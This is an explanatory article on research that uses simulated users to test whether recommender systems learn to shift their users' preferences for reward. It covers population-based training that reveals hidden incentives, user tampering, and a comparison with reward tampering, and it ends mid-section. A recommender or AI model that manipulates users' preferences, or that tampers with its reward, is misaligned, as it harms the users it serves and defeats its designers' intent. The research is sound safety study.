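# Simulated Users Built to Study Whether Recommender Systems Learn to Change Preferences

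## What are these simulated users, and why would researchers build them?

A recommender system is a program that chooses which items to show a user, such as the next video on a streaming site, the posts at the top of a social media feed, or the articles on the front page of a news app. Companies usually build these systems to increase clicks or some other measure of engagement. What people click depends on their preferences, which can shift with what they see, so a recommender that learns from clicks may also change the preferences it is learning about.

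Between 2020 and 2023, three groups of AI safety researchers asked whether a recommender system would learn to change its users' preferences because doing so would improve its score. Each group studied this with a small set of simulated users it had written, rather than with real people. A simulated user is a set of equations that determines what the user clicks and how the user's preferences change.

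*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) models a news service whose readers can develop new interests or leave. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models users who adjust their tastes to the content they expect to see, and uses them to test a method for predicting and limiting such changes before a recommender goes live. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023, first posted in 2021) models five readers of political news, from strong left to strong right.

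### Two ways to score better

Krueger and Maharaj's group start from a recommender that is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter by giving people new interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. For instance, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and its recommender's accuracy could then rise even if no reader changed their mind. For news, Krueger and colleagues regard making users easier to predict as a form of cheating, since the program has altered the task instead of solving it. The designers cared how the recommender became accurate, but the score measures only its accuracy.

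A feed scored on clicks has the same two routes, and an example with invented numbers shows how they can lead to different recommendations. Suppose a news app shows one article per visit. A reader, Dana, clicks on half of the gardening articles she sees and 30 percent of the political ones. Each political article she sees raises her chance of clicking the next political one by five percentage points, up to 80 percent.

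A recommender that has correctly learned Dana's present tastes will show her gardening every time and collect about 50 clicks in 100 visits. One that shows her only politics will collect about 77. It does worse over the first four visits, by half a click in total, then matches gardening on the fifth visit and gets a click 80 percent of the time from the eleventh onwards. Dana also becomes more predictable. Someone betting on a click at every visit would win half the time with gardening, and 80 percent of the time with politics once her tastes have finished changing.

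### The parts of the simulation

Dana is already a very simple simulated user. Her percentages for gardening and politics form a *choice model*, the rule that determines how likely a user is to choose each item shown, given their current preferences. The five-point increase is her *preference dynamics*, the rule for how her preferences change from one step to the next.

The recommender's *policy* is its rule for picking what to show given what has happened so far. After each choice, the recommender receives a *reward*, a number that training is meant to increase, which here could be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A simulation repeats a cycle in which the policy picks an article, the choice model determines the odds of a click, the program draws the outcome at random and gives the reward, and the preference dynamics update the user. The researcher can read the user's preferences at any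 point, but the recommender normally gets only the record of what it showed and what the user clicked.

How far ahead the reward counts makes a large difference. In *myopic training* only the immediate reward matters. *Long-horizon training* aims at the sum of rewards over many steps, usually with a discount factor, written γ, that sets the weight of later rewards against earlier ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

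With γ at 0, only the first term remains and the training is myopic. With γ close to 1, a click next month counts nearly as much as a click now. If Dana keeps visiting indefinitely, gardening is the better choice for any γ below about 0.82, and turning her towards politics is better above that, even though Dana, the articles and the definition of a click are the same in both cases.

Developers commonly train recommenders for long-term results using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally optimized for the short term but were increasingly optimizing for long-term engagement, and cited work at YouTube and Meta.

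Myopic recommenders can change people too. If gardening articles made Dana fonder of gardening, the myopic recommender would shift her tastes on every visit, but it would not choose articles in order to shift them. Carroll's group cite earlier simulations in which myopic systems pushed users in systematically undesirable directions. So removing the incentive to change preferences does not guarantee that they stay the same. Krueger's group think designers should not want that guarantee, because a recommender with an incentive to preserve preferences might interfere with changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

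### Russell's statement of the worry

The best-known version of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the Carroll study. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on the control of AI, he discusses social media algorithms that maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

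This is a strong claim, and its endnote cites no experiment, though it does narrow the claim. According to Russell, a simple supervised learning algorithm, which just learns to predict clicks from past examples, may not have this effect unless it is part of an A/B testing framework, in which a company compares rival versions on users. Reinforcement learning algorithms, and the simpler trial-and-error methods known as bandits, will have it if they use some representation of the user's state, and a history of interactions with the user is enough. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell repeated that content-selection algorithms will learn to make people click more predictably, but wrote only that this "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism.

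Others raised the matter before Russell. Carroll's group also cite a 2017 paper by Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter on social network algorithms as "unknowable manipulators". An early version of the Krueger study, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a machine learning workshop in 2019, some months before Russell's book. In it, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues warned that recommended content can change users' preferences or drive users away, and that some kinds of training could create a hidden incentive to cause this. Kasirzadeh and Evans start from Russell's argument.

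### Whether a learner acts on an incentive

Russell moves quickly from the fact that changing users would be rewarded to the conclusion that algorithms learn to change them. The 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues provides terms for distinguishing these two claims.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. In this sense, Dana's app has an incentive to steer her towards politics, whatever program is running it, because doing so would get more clicks. In an example from Krueger's group, an incentive to drive users away is present whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others.

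An incentive is *hidden* from a learner that would pick up the behaviour it rewards no more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. The intended case is a myopic recommender that never receives information about how its choices change the readership. In a more familiar example from machine learning, a model could get a better test score by fitting itself to the test answers, so developers withhold the test data during training. The incentive is still present, but the model cannot learn from it.

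The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. Long-horizon training can reveal the incentive to change Dana's tastes. Less obviously, so can population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Each learner may be myopic, but the procedure compares learners after their choices have had time to affect the users. A learner that happens to have lost its unpredictable readers can then score well and get copied. Russell's exception for A/B testing is similar, because there too something outside the learner compares results and keeps the winner.

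Last, an incentive is *pursued* if the learner acts on it. A recommender that steers Dana to politics to get more clicks later is pursuing its incentive. A recommender that could learn to do this may still fail to, because working out which recommendations drive people away might be too hard, or because better predictions might offer a larger and easier gain.

This last gap makes experiments hard to interpret. If a recommender doesn't change its users' preferences, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may have had too little training, too little capacity or bad luck. Krueger's group therefore started with extremely simple test environments, where they could be more confident than on a commercial platform that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

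### What logs and live tests leave out

Researchers build simulated users partly because platforms' records, though enormous, show only how people responded to whatever recommender was running at the time. If Dana's app has always shown her gardening, its log contains nothing about how she would respond to ten political articles in a row, which a new recommender might try. Carroll and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for simulating users. They needed to evaluate recommenders that interact with users, and a fixed dataset cannot react to what a new recommender shows.

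Researchers also build simulated users because preferences can't be observed directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of Alice and Bob, two students new to a platform who have each received the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to read the next article, which is about federal politics. It is equally hard to infer a change in preferences from a change in clicks, since a person may click more on politics because their tastes have changed or because the feed no longer offers much else.

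A live test would deal with the first problem, since real people do react to a new recommender. Carroll's group cite several studies that intervened on real users, including one from 2014 that altered people's moods. But researchers still can't observe preferences directly in a live test, and the test itself raises an ethical problem. To find out whether long-horizon training produces a manipulative recommender, they would have to train one on real people, and a positive result would mean that it had manipulated them. Carroll's group mention the high cost of collecting data with unsafe policies and the risk of harmful side effects. They think logs are useful and propose to learn preference dynamics from them, but to check whether such a method recovers people's preferences, they needed users whose preferences they already knew.

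Simulated users make that check possible, and the researcher can also reset them. In a talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues showed the same group of users under a fixed, a myopic and a long-horizon recommender, on a scale of tastes from sensationalized news to dry journalism. No live test can put the same people through three different histories. Simulation also lets researchers test for what Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering*, in which a recommender uses its recommendations to change a user's preferences so that later recommendations earn more reward. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A researcher can create that world for Dana by setting the five-point increase to zero and retraining the recommender.

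Simulation platforms for recommender research already existed, but all three groups wrote their own small environments and acknowledged how much they had left out. Krueger's group call their news service "an extremely crude representation of reality" and stress that its users change by construction, so the open question is whether a different training method makes them change faster or further. Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted an environment in which polarizing a reader was possible and rewarded, so that they could test whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to do it. They did not try to reproduce political polarization in detail. Such experiments can show how a learning algorithm behaves if preferences change in a certain way, but finding out whether anyone's preferences do change that way requires evidence about people.

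## How did a simulated news service show that a change of training method can increase shifts in its users?

Krueger and colleagues changed only the training method and kept the users and the score the same. They made this comparison first in two tiny test problems and then in a simulated news service.

Krueger's group were looking for *auto-induced distributional shift*, or ADS. Distributional shift is any change over time in the data a learning system receives, and it is auto-induced when the system's own outputs cause it. If a program that predicts car crashes is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, its data shift, but the weather causes that shift, not the program. Some auto-induced shifts are welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes its own predictions false because drivers brake. Others could do harm. The group cite a medical dataset in which asthma patients had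 a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital treated them less aggressively because of that prediction, more of them might die.

The group distinguish two kinds of shift on a news site. *Covariate shift* is a change in who visits, as when moderate readers leave. *Concept shift* is a change in what a given type of reader clicks, as when the readers who stay grow fonder of politics, and only this kind involves a change in anyone's preferences. In the usual notation, where x is the reader and y the article clicked, covariate shift changes P(x) and concept shift changes P(y|x).

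### Population-based training

Most of the experiments changed the training method by adding population-based training (PBT). In ordinary training, a learner repeatedly adjusts its *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine its output, to do better on the data it is given. At the end of each *interval* (a fixed number of training steps), PBT also replaces the worst 20 percent of the learners with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, and randomly alters settings such as the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each adjustment.

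Population-based training (PBT) is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer loop improves the learners that an inner loop is training. Many outer loops only choose settings, but PBT also copies the learners' parameters many times in a single run, so it can spread a behaviour through the population directly. Krueger's group chose it partly for this reason.

The inner loops in the experiments are myopic, so the incentive to cause a shift should be hidden from them. The experiments test whether the incentive stays hidden when an outer loop chooses among the learners.

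### A prediction task with a shortcut

The group call their two small problems *unit tests*, after the short checks programmers run on single pieces of software. In each test, a learner can score well either in the intended way or by changing future data, and it fails if it uses the second method.

In the first test, the learner has to predict two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. It receives no input. The simulation draws both numbers from normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero:

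y₁ ~ N(0, s·σ²)

y₂ ~ N(0, 1)

The second entry in each bracket is the variance, a measure of spread. The hidden state s is either 0 or 1. When s is 1, y₁ varies and nobody can predict it exactly. When s is 0, y₁ is always exactly zero. The state at the next step is 0 if the learner's current prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. (The paper's introduction has the two targets the other way round; these are the formal definitions.)

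The learner's loss is its mean squared error, so the best predictions for the current step are always both zero. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes σ² from it at the next. If σ² is greater than 0.25, a learner that minimized the sum of its errors over all steps would make this worse prediction every time. A myopic learner should not, because its current loss does not include the reduction at the next step.

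Here the inner loop was stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting parameters a little at a time to reduce the current loss. It passed the test on its own, but often failed when PBT was added and ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. This is probably because the targets are random, so training makes the predictions wander, and some learners have a prediction for y₂ above 0.5 for a while. Their y₁ is then easier to predict, which can put them among the best learners when PBT makes its copies.

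### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other unit test uses reinforcement learning. In the classic prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Krueger's group replaced the second player with the learner's own action from the step before. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
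|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns half a point more immediately, but it moves the learner to the upper row for the next step, where every reward is a full point lower. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is the better long-term policy, but the designers want the learner to maximize only the immediate reward, so they want it to defect. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now for better conditions later, just as a recommender might give up some clicks today to get more predictable readers.

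The learner cannot observe its previous action. Its policy is one number, which sets its probability of defecting. The inner loop adjusts this number with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when it has led to a higher reward. The discount factor γ is set to 0.

Krueger's group also varied how much the immediate and later rewards conflict. In the main version, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point. When they removed this reduction, a myopic learner had no reason to prefer either action, and when they made cooperation raise the immediate reward, even a myopic learner should have cooperated. They used these variants as baselines to distinguish a real bias towards long-term reward from random behaviour or poor training.

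### How myopic learners came to cooperate

Without PBT, the learners nearly always ended up defecting, as intended. With PBT, they often cooperated, particularly in large populations (the group tried 10, 100 and 1,000) and with short intervals. The group had expected both effects, since a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner and a shorter interval gives PBT more chances to copy it.

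If one learner always cooperates and all the others always defect, the cooperator gets 0 on the last step of a ten-step interval and each defector gets −1/2. PBT ranks learners on that step alone, so it copies the cooperator. It can favor cooperation without adding up rewards over time because the reward on the last step depends partly on what the learner did on the step before.

The result is stranger when the interval is a single step, because PBT then compares and copies learners after every action. Krueger's group work through an example with five learners that all cooperate until one of them switches to defecting:

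- On the first step, the defector gets 1/2 and the others get 0. PBT replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of the defector.
- On the second step, the copy gets 1/2, since the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector gets −1/2. PBT overwrites the original with the copy, which has the same policy.

The paper ends the example there and says that the cycle repeats, but applying the same rule for a few more steps gives a different result. On the third step, both defectors follow their own defections and get −1/2, while the three cooperators get 0, so PBT replaces a defector with a cooperator. By the end of the fifth step, it has replaced the other defector too, and all five learners cooperate. This happens because defection gives a higher reward only while it spreads to places where a learner has just cooperated.

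The group suggest two mechanisms. An outer loop can select for results over a longer period than the inner loop considers. It can also pick up a correlation between cooperation and reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, and so tends to get a higher reward. They tested each mechanism with an algorithm that has only that mechanism.

To test the effect of the longer period, the researchers replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop and trained it on the total reward over the interval. Some cooperation appeared, but only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop that adds up rewards over several steps can therefore produce cooperation without PBT.

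### Q-learning without an outer loop

To test the correlation, they used *Q-learning*, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Here γ was 0 and the learner could not see its previous action, so its estimates were just the average rewards it had received for defecting and for cooperating. It chose at random on 10 percent of steps so that it would keep trying both actions.

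If the learner had cooperated and defected equally often just before each kind of action, its average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But its actions come in runs. During a run of cooperation, most acts of cooperation follow another and earn 0 instead of −1. During a run of defection, most defections earn −1/2. The averages therefore mix the effect of each action with the effect of the action before it.

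Cooperation can persist even though an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average reward for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner starts choosing to defect, but each defection after the first earns −1/2, so the average falls and the learner returns to cooperating. In runs that failed, both averages stayed near −0.07 and the learner cooperated on roughly 80 to 90 percent of steps. In runs that passed, the averages were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The −0.45 matches the expected average for a learner that defects on 95 percent of steps, since 0.95 × (−1/2) + 0.05 × 1/2 = −0.45.

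Ten of 30 runs failed. Some were still failing after the group extended them from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though this does not prove that the failure is permanent.

Krueger's group started each learner in these runs with one invented memory, of defecting after a defection and receiving −1/2. They also set the previous action to "cooperate", which it would otherwise have been only half the time. The learner therefore began with a loss recorded for defection, and its first act of cooperation earned 0. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect.

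Setting γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but the experiment gives no reason to think that Q-learning commonly fails in this way. Krueger's doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), nevertheless presents the failure of apparently myopic algorithms such as Q-learning as the project's main result, and the unit tests as its main contribution. The evidence from PBT is broader, because its failures occurred from ordinary random starts and across several population sizes.

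### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger's group also proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates improves the next reward available in the copy it is leaving, but a different learner collects that reward.

The lone cooperator among defectors now does badly because it keeps arriving in copies where another learner has just defected. It gets −1 every time, while the learner that follows it gets 1/2 and the other defectors get −1/2. PBT now removes the cooperator instead of copying it. For this to work fully, the number of learners must be larger than the interval, so that PBT ranks the learners before any of them returns to a copy it has already visited. The copies must also not influence each other.

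In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners trained without PBT. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also worked for Q-learning, where none of the runs ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. In Q-learning, it breaks the link between a learner's present action and its own previous one, so defecting earns half a point more on average, as it should according to the table.

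### The news service

The simulated news service has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader visits, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the reader clicks on an article. In *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning*, also a doctoral thesis, Maharaj (2022) reports having suggested these experiments. Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018) had earlier modelled a changing user base, but they wanted to exploit the change to improve results. The newer model also includes features of the users, so researchers can separate changes in who visits from changes in what they like.

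Each type of reader x has a *loyalty*, g[x], which affects how often readers of that type visit. It also has ten *interests*, W[x, 1] to W[x, 10], one for each type of article. If a reader of type x visits and the recommender puts an article of type a on top, the simulation makes four updates:

1. g[x] becomes g[x] + α₁ · W[x, a]
2. W[x, a] becomes W[x, a] + α₂, and then the simulation divides all ten interests of type x by the square root of the sum of their squares
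3. the next reader's type is a random draw from softmax(g)
4. the article this reader clicks is a random draw from softmax(W[x]), where x is now the new reader's type

*Softmax* turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the total, so larger numbers get larger probabilities. The division in the second update keeps the sum of the squares of a type's interests at 1, so interest in one topic can grow only if interest in others shrinks.

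The loyalty update represents self-selection, in which people return to a service that shows them things they like. The interest update represents the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Krueger's group assume that this effect increases interest in similar stories. In the terms used for Dana, the second update is the preference dynamics and the fourth is the choice model. The loyalty update has no counterpart in Dana's app, which had only one reader.

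The group set α₁ to 0.03 and α₂ to 0.003. Take a type of reader who is equally interested in all ten topics, so that each interest is 0.3162, and suppose that every type starts with a loyalty of zero. (In the experiments, the loyalties started at small random values around zero.) The recommender puts politics on top. The updates are then:

- loyalty rises from 0 to 0.03 × 0.3162 = 0.0095, and this type's share of future visits from 10 percent to 10.09 percent
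- interest in politics rises to 0.3192, and the division brings it back to 0.3189
- each of the other nine interests falls from 0.3162 to 0.3159
- the chance that this type of reader clicks on politics at the next visit rises from 10 percent to 10.03 percent

These changes are tiny, but they add up. About 380 showings of politics would raise this type's interest in it from 0.32 to 0.9. Loyalty grows faster. A type would gain 3 points of loyalty after 100 visits in which the top article matched an interest close to 1. The odds that the next visitor would be of this type, rather than a type whose loyalty had not changed, would then be about 20 times higher than before.

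The updates to interest and loyalty don't depend on clicks. Interest in the top article's topic rises even if the reader ignores the article, and the top article doesn't affect what the reader clicks during that visit. Readers never formally leave the service. A type's loyalty falls only if its interest in the article is negative, but a type whose loyalty grows slowly will make up a shrinking share of visits.

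### What the recommenders did

Each recommender was a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It received the visitor's type and learned to predict which type of article the visitor would click. It chose the top article by sampling from its predicted probabilities. Its supervised training concerned only the current visit, so nothing in the inner loop rewarded it for changing readers.

Krueger's group trained 20 of these recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the news service. The copies started with identical readers and then diverged. In one condition the recommenders only trained, while in the other PBT also ranked them by accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst with copies of the best. PBT made no random changes to settings here, so the two conditions differed only in the copying. The group ran 20 trials of each condition, and each trial with PBT used the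 same random seed as one without it.

The researchers measured the change in a type's interests by the cosine distance between its initial and current interests. This distance is 0 if the balance of interests has stayed the same, and would be 0.68 for a type that began equally interested in ten topics and ended up interested in only one. They measured the change in the readership by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It would reach 2.3 if ten equally common types gave way to a single one.

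With population-based training (PBT), accuracy rose faster and ended higher. The readership and the readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. A single type of reader typically came to dominate the readership within a few hundred steps. The researchers continued the runs past that point to check that the extra shift was not just a temporary effect of faster learning.

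A more accurate recommender would be expected to cause more change here, because it shows readers their favourite topics more often and each showing strengthens the preference. PBT could therefore have increased the shifts just by improving accuracy, without selecting recommenders because of the shifts they caused. To account for this, Krueger's group compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less shift than the others below 60 percent accuracy, but more above it, both in interests and in the readership. The group concluded that only fairly strong recommenders could respond to the incentive that PBT revealed.

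This comparison is better than looking at total shift, but it does not rule out a simpler explanation. It pools all steps of all runs, and shifts accumulate as a run goes on. Recommenders trained with PBT reach high accuracy sooner, so they may spend more of the run at high accuracy while their readers continue to drift. Their average shift at high accuracy could be greater even if PBT had never selected a recommender for changing its readers. The low shift below 60 percent accuracy also fits this explanation, since recommenders trained with PBT would have passed through those levels early in the run.

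A more direct test would keep PBT but rank the recommenders as if their readers' interests had never changed. Farquhar and colleagues (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022) later did this in a version of the same news service, and readers' interests drifted less.

### An inconsistency in the published equations

The reported accuracies do not fit the equations as printed. The squares of a type's ten interests must add up to 1, which limits how far one interest can exceed the others. A type interested in one topic and indifferent to the others has interests of 1, 0, 0 and so on, and softmax gives its favourite topic a probability of e / (e + 9), or 23 percent. The highest possible probability is 24 percent, with one interest at 0.95 and the other nine at −0.11. Even a perfect recommender could not predict clicks with more than 24 percent accuracy over the long run, but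 Krueger's group report accuracies above 60 percent.

The simulation they ran therefore probably differed from the one they printed, most likely in the choice model. Farquhar and colleagues write that they kept the original set-up, but in their account the reader clicks on the article shown with a probability equal to the reader's interest, without a softmax. An interest of 0.9 then means a 90 percent chance of a click, and accuracies above 60 percent are easy to reach. The task would also change, from guessing which of ten articles a reader will pick to showing one that the reader will accept. Maharaj gives no equations, but describes each type of reader as having "a distribution of interests over a set of topics", which could also mean that the interests served directly as probabilities.

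Neither account establishes what the original program did, and Krueger and colleagues posted only one version of their paper, in September 2020, with no later correction. The main comparison can still hold, because both conditions used the same simulation, whatever its exact equations were. The 60 percent threshold is less reliable, because a news service built from the printed equations could never reach it, and the threshold's position presumably depends on how the simulation turns interests into clicks.

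### How far the result depends on the settings

Krueger's group reran the experiment with other values of α₁ and α₂. The pattern held as long as the types of reader were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

They conjecture a reason for the condition on the rates. When the readership changes, a recommender can still use what it has learned about the types that remain, but when interests change, some of what it has learned becomes wrong. If interests change too quickly, the recommenders may have to relearn so much that PBT cannot favour the ones that cause useful shifts. The two rates are hard to compare in any case, because one adds to loyalty, which has no limit, and the other changes interests, whose squares must always sum to 1.

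The news service can make its readers more predictable by changing who reads it or by changing individual readers' tastes. PBT produced the extra shift in settings where the readership could change faster than individual tastes. This differs from the usual picture of a feed that gradually changes a person's tastes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that selection among recommenders can speed up a change in the whole audience than that it would do so if only individual preferences could change.

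Context swapping did not help in the news service. It made no significant difference to the speed or size of the shifts with PBT, and mainly slowed learning without it. PBT ranked the 20 recommenders every ten steps, so none returned to the same readers between rankings, which met the condition that had mattered in the unit tests.

Krueger's group think the method is unsuited to this environment because the copies become different from one another. In the unit tests, a learner moves between copies that have the same rules and the same best immediate action. In the news service, readers in one copy may come to like mostly politics, while readers in another come to like mostly sport. A recommender that moves at every step has to predict clicks for all of these audiences, and what it has learned from one may be wrong for the next. Swapping can stop a recommender from benefiting from the changes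 it causes in its own readers, but the readers still become more interested in whatever they see.

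## How did a recommender learn to polarize its simulated readers?

Krueger's group used myopic recommenders and an outer loop, but Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a single recommender for long-term reward. Their simulated readers come to prefer their own political side more strongly when the recommender shows them articles from the other side. Those articles get few clicks, so polarizing readers lowers the recommender's reward at first and can raise it only later, once their preferences have changed.

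### The route through the reader's preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans first analysed the problem with a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing in which arrows show how a decision can affect its outcome. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for whatever the decision-maker is trying to maximize, and circles for everything else. Their diagram of a media recommender includes this sequence:

1. The recommender picks an article, using only its record of past recommendations and clicks.
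2. The article may change the user's preferences, which the recommender cannot see.
3. The new preferences affect whether the user clicks on the next article, and so what goes into the record.
4. The reward depends on how the record has changed, for instance on whether it contains one more click.

The first, simpler diagram left out preferences, so it could not explain why Alice and Bob, whose records are identical, have different chances of clicking on the next article.

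An article can therefore lead to reward in two ways. It can get a click itself, which is what the designers want, or it can change the user's preferences so that later articles get more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that redesigning the record cannot prevent the second, because what people read affects what interests them, and a recommender with no record of how its recommendations had performed would lose the advantage of reinforcement learning.

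The second route creates what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, a decision-maker has this incentive on a variable if it can affect the variable and doing so changes its reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence it and so has no incentive to control it.

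For the formal definition, let D be the decision, X the variable and U the total reward. Write X_d for the value X would take if the decision were d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where both expected values take into account what the decision-maker has observed. In Dana's case, the left side is the number of clicks to expect if she saw the article the app actually chose but had the tastes that a different article would have given her. If that number differs from the ordinary expected number, her tastes are a means of getting clicks.

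A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if its arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. Everitt and colleagues proved this for diagrams with a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. The test needs no numbers, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is. It doesn't even show that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The arrows could be there even if no article changed Dana's tastes.

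### When tampering is learnable and when a recommender exploits it

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that a recommender has an *instrumental goal* to change a user's preferences in some direction if it has an instrumental control incentive on them and the change would also increase its expected reward. Their first definition is that user tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at some time.

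User tampering is not learnable for a myopic recommender, because in this diagram the changed preferences affect only later rewards.

Under the second definition, a recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if its learned policy, π, differs in at least one state from π′, the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

Taken literally, this definition covers too much. A policy meets it by differing from π′ in a single state, and two training runs in the same world can produce policies that differ by that much. A recommender might also differ from π′ because it has correctly adjusted to a change it never aimed to cause. Suppose it has shown a left-wing reader ten right-wing articles, and these have made the reader keener on left-wing ones. Even a myopic recommender would then have more reason to choose a left-wing article than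 it would in a world without influence. To show that a recommender uses its influence as a means, researchers also need to check whether it gives up clicks early on and recovers them later.

### Why changing a user is not the same as changing the reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) had earlier suggested a different classification in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies programs that interfere with the process that determines their reward. In one example, a program moves around a grid and is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Two squares on the grid control whether diamonds and rocks count as plus one or minus one. The program gets the most reward by setting both to plus one and then pushing both into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues suggest that social media algorithms would also be tampering with their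 reward process if their intended task was to provide useful content and they influenced users' emotions to get more "likes".

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree that a social media recommender tampers with its reward function when it polarizes a reader. The reward function is an explicit rule, such as one point per click, and polarizing the reader makes clicks more likely without changing how many points each one earns. They therefore class user tampering as tampering with the *transition function*. In reinforcement learning, this function gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, and the reader's behaviour is part of it. A recommender would be tampering with its reward function if it rewrote its own code to count every click twice.

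The distinction matters because remedies for one problem may not work for the other. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider four remedies for reward function tampering and reject three. Those three work only if the hidden quantity behind the reward doesn't affect later states, but a user's preferences affect every later click.

The fourth remedy is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, which Everitt and colleagues had proposed for content recommendation in *Agent Incentives*. A separately trained model would estimate how likely the user, with their original opinions, would be to click on each post, perhaps by predicting how many clicks the post would get if the user saw it on its own. Changing the user's opinions would then not increase the recommender's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans agree that this removes the incentive, but they point out that if someone independently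 becomes interested in politics, a recommender that relies on an old model will keep showing them very little of it. To update the model safely, designers would have to separate changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, a problem that Carroll's group also worked on.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Kasirzadeh and Evans concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning was either unsafe or almost certainly unviable as a business. They softened this in the published version, urging "significant caution" until there are practical designs that protect against user tampering. They suggest, but did not test, combining several models that each represent a group with an interest in the recommendations, such as users, content creators, or society at large. All except the users' model could use reinforcement learning.

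### Three sources and five readers

The simulation has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one reader and gets one point for every click. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97 percent as much as a click on the first. The recommender's state consists of six counters, which record how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the reader has clicked.

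Training uses five readers, with these initial chances of clicking on an article from each source:

| Reader | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the reader's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a *polarization factor*, drawn at random from between 1.01 and 1.10 (1.055 on average). In the same way, right-wing readers who see a left-wing article become more likely to click on right-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

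Only articles from the opposing side change a reader, and their effect never fades. It occurs whether or not the reader clicks on them. Polarization here means only that a reader responds more strongly to their own side's articles, since they are no less likely than before to click on the other side's. The centrist reader belongs to neither side and never changes.

### What polarizing a reader costs and earns

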